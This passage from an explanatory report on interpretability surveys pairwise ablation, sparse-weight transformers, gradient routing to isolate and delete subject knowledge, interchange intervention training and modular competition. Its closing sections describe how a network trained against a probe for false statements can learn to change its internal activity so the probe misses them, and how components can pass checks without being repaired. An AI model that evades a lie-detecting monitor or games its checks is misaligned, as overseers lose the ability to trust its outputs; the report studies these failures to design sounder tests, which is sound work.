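The program could try all 24 single removals but only 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and had to predict the rest. Removing components one at a time identified the critical ones perfectly, as did looking at the size of the weights. For redundant pairs, the program's average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.54. The comparison method adds up the effects of single removals, so it predicts no interaction for any pair. It scored 0.011, which is the chance level when three of the 276 pairs are redundant.

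The program mostly failed on complementary pairs, scoring 0.016, because it did not predict the pairs it had not tried. The system's construction guarantees a negative difference for those pairs, so pairwise removal would have found them if the program had tried all 276 pairs. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of components, and a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs.

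Setting a component's value can sometimes expose redundancy without removing components in pairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting one component to 0 never changes the output, but setting it to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the component can affect it.

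Averaging over all cases can hide the roles that a method misses. On pairs that the program had not tried, adding up single effects gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the program, because most pairs do not interact. On pairs chosen for their interactions, adding up single effects gave an error of 0.054, compared with 0.028 for the program. A tester should measure a method's error rates separately for each role, because a method that finds every critical component but no redundant ones could still have a high overall catch rate on a benchmark with few redundant components.

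## Training the structure to hold without spoiling the test

When a component fails a check, the check may be wrong. If few components are broken, many of the flagged ones will work as designed, so the designer should repeat the check with a control and then try a different check before changing the network.

Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things, but researchers who wanted each neuron to represent one concept may have blamed the networks too soon. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a new activation function, the function that turns a neuron's total input into its output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this change increased the share of neurons that responded to a single understandable concept without making the models worse at predicting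 text. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged.

But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that is positive for dogs and negative for dates would seem to mix the two concepts in any test that ignored the sign, so part of the problem may have been how researchers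 read the neurons.

### Remedies in order of what they guarantee

If the failure is real, the designer can drop the claim, as most designers of mixture-of-experts models can drop the claim that their experts are readable. To keep the claim, the designer needs to change the network's training or its structure.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the component can compute | The restriction holds whatever the weights are | The component does another job that the restriction allows |
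| Control which data or gradients reach it | Labelled data change only the chosen weights | Other weights learn the same thing from other data |
| Add a loss on its internal behaviour | If the loss reaches zero, the component passes that test on the training inputs | It fails on new inputs, or passes without doing the job |
| Encourage modules to separate | Nothing about any particular job | The modules divide the work in a way nobody wanted |

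Convolution and a counting module with no weights both provide the first kind of guarantee. But a strong guarantee can be hard to obtain, and it may not cover the job the designer cares about.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Mask training found such small circuits in weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues start with an ordinary network. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually reduce the number they keep. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and the limit is two, they keep 0.9 and 0.4 and set the other two to zero. Gradient descent still updates the zeros, so a weight that was set to zero can return if it becomes large enough to be kept.

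This limits how many connections a neuron has, so a person has less to search through, but it does not assign the neuron a function. The two neurons and two attention channels in the circuit that closes quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

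Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because those weights can go in more places. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

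OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing models instead. As a first step, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their internal values at each layer. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

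Small circuits for chosen tasks do not show that the rest of a sparse model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested individual weights on general text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and this partial restoration lowers it to 2.02, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

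| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the rule (%) | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity seems to help, although about 90 per cent of the sparse story model's nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Part of the gap may be because single weights in ordinary models have such small effects that there is little to describe. Scores on the original text can also be misleading. In the table, Pythia's score falls from 12 per cent to almost nothing on new text.

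A readable circuit may also differ from what the model does. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' real computations. Weight sparsity makes a network easier to inspect, but the resulting circuits still need the same tests as any others.

### Controlling where the network learns

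A designer who wants a network to store what it learns about a subject in a particular place can control which weights learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by leaving the network's output calculation unchanged but blocking part of the gradient during the backward pass. For example, text about viruses might update only a chosen group of neurons.

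Suppose a network outputs (u + v)x and the correct output is 6x. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises them equally until each is 3, so deleting u still leaves an output of 3x. If the designer routes these examples to u, so that they update only that weight, training ends at u = 6 and v = 0, and deleting u reduces the output to zero.

Now suppose half of the examples have no label, so they update both weights. With small steps and evenly mixed examples, u learns twice as fast as v, and training ends at u = 4 and v = 2. Deleting u still removes two thirds of the function. If we instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained on the rest, the network would learn the whole function.

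Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen region predicts something well, little error remains for other weights to learn from. When they routed only the word "California" to one number in a language model's hidden state, that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

They then tried to remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 0.7 billion weights. During training, they routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text, and gave it two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. The table shows how far the loss was above its original value.

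| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining on two virology texts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, ignoring the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the region initially hurt performance on ordinary text more than on virology, so the region was not exclusively a virology module. The loss was greater on virology only after the repair, when the model typically assigned the correct next token about 17 per cent less probability on virology and 3 per cent less on web text. The effect went beyond the routed words, but it was modest.

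Later versions separate subjects better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which labelled biology articles update only the biology weights. The model processes some of the other articles with those weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia this way and then deleted the biology weights. This reduced the model's general knowledge by about as much as training it with 5 or 6 per cent less computation would have.

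To find out whether the biology knowledge was gone or only hidden, the researchers retrained the model on biology and counted the steps until it matched a model that had never lost that knowledge. It took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology and then "unlearned" it by a standard method needed only 50. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000.

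Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each restricted subject beside every feed-forward layer, and tested models with up to 5 billion weights. They scored models by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In one experiment on children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on story categories whose modules were switched on and 0.94 on general stories. Separately trained models that had never seen the restricted categories scored 0.96 on both.

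The model keeps some ability on a subject after that subject's module is switched off. On one removed category, the modular model scored 0.61 and a model that had never seen that category scored 0.65, because other stories teach most of the same language. The method helped most in an experiment that used real texts on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, with half of the training data unlabeled. Removed subjects scored 0.60 there with the modules and 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive later training, such as training to follow instructions. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

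*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models. It freezes everything except the experts and routers, lets hazardous text update only a few chosen experts, and trains the other experts on general text with the chosen ones unavailable. The hope is that the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts will fade.

Gradient routing gives the designer more control over where a network learns a subject than over how it computes an answer. It suits a claim such as "this module holds the network's knowledge of virology". It would not make one module find dogs and the next count them, because both modules have to learn from the same pictures.

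### Adding the swap test to the loss

For a claim about intermediate steps, the designer can train the network on the value-swap test itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The designer chooses the place that should hold a variable and trains the weights to match, whereas DAS keeps the weights fixed and searches for the place.

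Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if two bits, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network answers all four inputs correctly. The designer wants h₁ to represent p and h₂ to represent q.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping p gives the algorithm two ones, so its answer is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. Their sum is 0.95, so the answer is "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way. One gradient step on this pair raises the weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold to about 0.95, and slightly increases the influence of both hidden units. All 32 swaps then work, and the network still answers every ordinary input correctly.

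In larger networks, the gradient flows back through both runs, so the weights below the swap learn from the base and the source. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on pictures of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. They assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer. They left certain digits out of each of the other three positions in the training pictures, then included them in the test pictures.

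| Training | Right answers, training (%) | Right answers, test (%) | Successful swaps, training (%) | Successful swaps, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Extra pictures made by swapping quarters | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Swap loss, same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| Swap loss, any position | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |

The network trained on swaps within the same position passed the swap test almost perfectly on its training data but failed on new pictures. Allowing swaps between positions solved the problem, probably because it exposed the later layers to digits in positions where they had never occurred. The extra pictures helped nearly as much for the same reason, so the swap loss explains only part of the improvement.

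The swap loss made a clearer difference when Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences relate. Training on extra sentences gave perfect answers but very few successful swaps. With the swap loss, both answers and swaps were nearly 100 per cent correct when the variable was placed in layer 6 or later. The swap loss helped much less on a task that required following commands in a grid. For routes in a new direction, the network got none right after ordinary training and 0.3 per cent right with the swap loss. Adding a loss for reading the intended values directly from the network raised this to 14.7 per cent.

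The result also depends on where the designer places each variable. In the digit task, placing variables in later layers did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes, notes that different placements can give different results.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. But zero loss doesn't guarantee that a module meant to add a and b does so. As in the addition network, the module can pass on a and b unchanged and still succeed on every swap meant for their sum.

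### Encouraging modules to compete

In the weakest remedy, the designer asks for separate modules without saying what each should do. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, from August 2026, keeps only the block of neurons that responds most strongly to each picture. An extra loss rewards choosing a block clearly for each picture and using the blocks evenly across all pictures.

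A network with four blocks scored 57.8 per cent on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 58.8 for an ordinary network. The mutual information between a picture's class and the strongest block rose from 0.036 to 0.649 nats, out of a possible 1.39. Classes in the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same block about three times as often as they would by chance.

Ablation gave a weaker result. Removing a block from the competitive network lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. In the ordinary network, divided into the same blocks, the drops were 32.2 and 21.6, a gap of 10.6. Competition raised mutual information 18-fold in that layer but hardly changed the gap. In the next layer, it widened the gap from 6.8 to 18.2 points.

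### When the check becomes part of training

The extra loss in that study rewards clear and even choices of block, which is close to what the mutual information measures. A large improvement in mutual information is therefore less informative than an improvement in the ablation test would be. The same problem affects any check that a designer adds to the loss.

Suppose 100 components are broken and a test catches 90 of them. The designer retrains those 90 until they all pass. If training repairs half of them and makes the other half pass without repairing them, 55 broken components remain and the test catches none of them. A second test that also catches 90 per cent of broken components, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, would catch about 50.

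The designer should therefore reserve at least one test that differs from those used in training, and run it on new inputs. For a module that should add a and b, the reserved test could check whether a classifier can recover a and b separately from the module's output. For a module that should hold all the biology, it could measure how quickly the network relearns biology after the module is removed.

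Cloud and colleagues used a reserved test in an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress pictures into 32 numbers and rebuild them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They also trained separate decoders, each of which tried to rebuild every digit from only one half, without letting those decoders influence the compression. The decoder for the second half could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for the other digits. This is good evidence that the split worked, because nothing in training rewarded the network for making that decoder fail.

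A reserved test also loses value if the designer uses it to choose among training runs. If each broken network has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is about 88 per cent. The final test should use fresh inputs and run only once, on the network the designer has already chosen.

### Working with gradient descent

Some researchers think that a well-designed training signal can avoid much of this problem. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that many attempts fail because they work against what the model is learning from the data. In its example, a designer trains a model on text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate, but wants it to learn only the mathematics. Removing the "pirate" direction from the gradient will not work for long, because the model learns another way to represent the style.

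The network that outputs (u + v)x shows why. If the designer blocks every update to u but the data still require 6x, v grows to 6. Gradient routing instead trains the function into a chosen part of the network, which the designer deletes afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also argue that routing leaves the training objective unchanged, so it does not reward the network for hiding anything.

Goodfire also reports that training against a probe can work. If the gradient flows through a probe that detects false statements, the network can learn to change its internal activity so that the probe misses them. Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. Training could not alter the copy's weights, so a change in the model's own internal activity could not raise the reward unless the text it wrote also changed. The method reduced false statements over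 billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

This is evidence that training on a check need not ruin it. The model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy fails to recognise, so the statements still need a separate test for truth. Goodfire accepts the need for independent tests and suggests using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones afterwards. But it warns that tools built on the same assumptions may miss the same things. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder, for example, could both miss a concept that the network stores in a form neither can represent.
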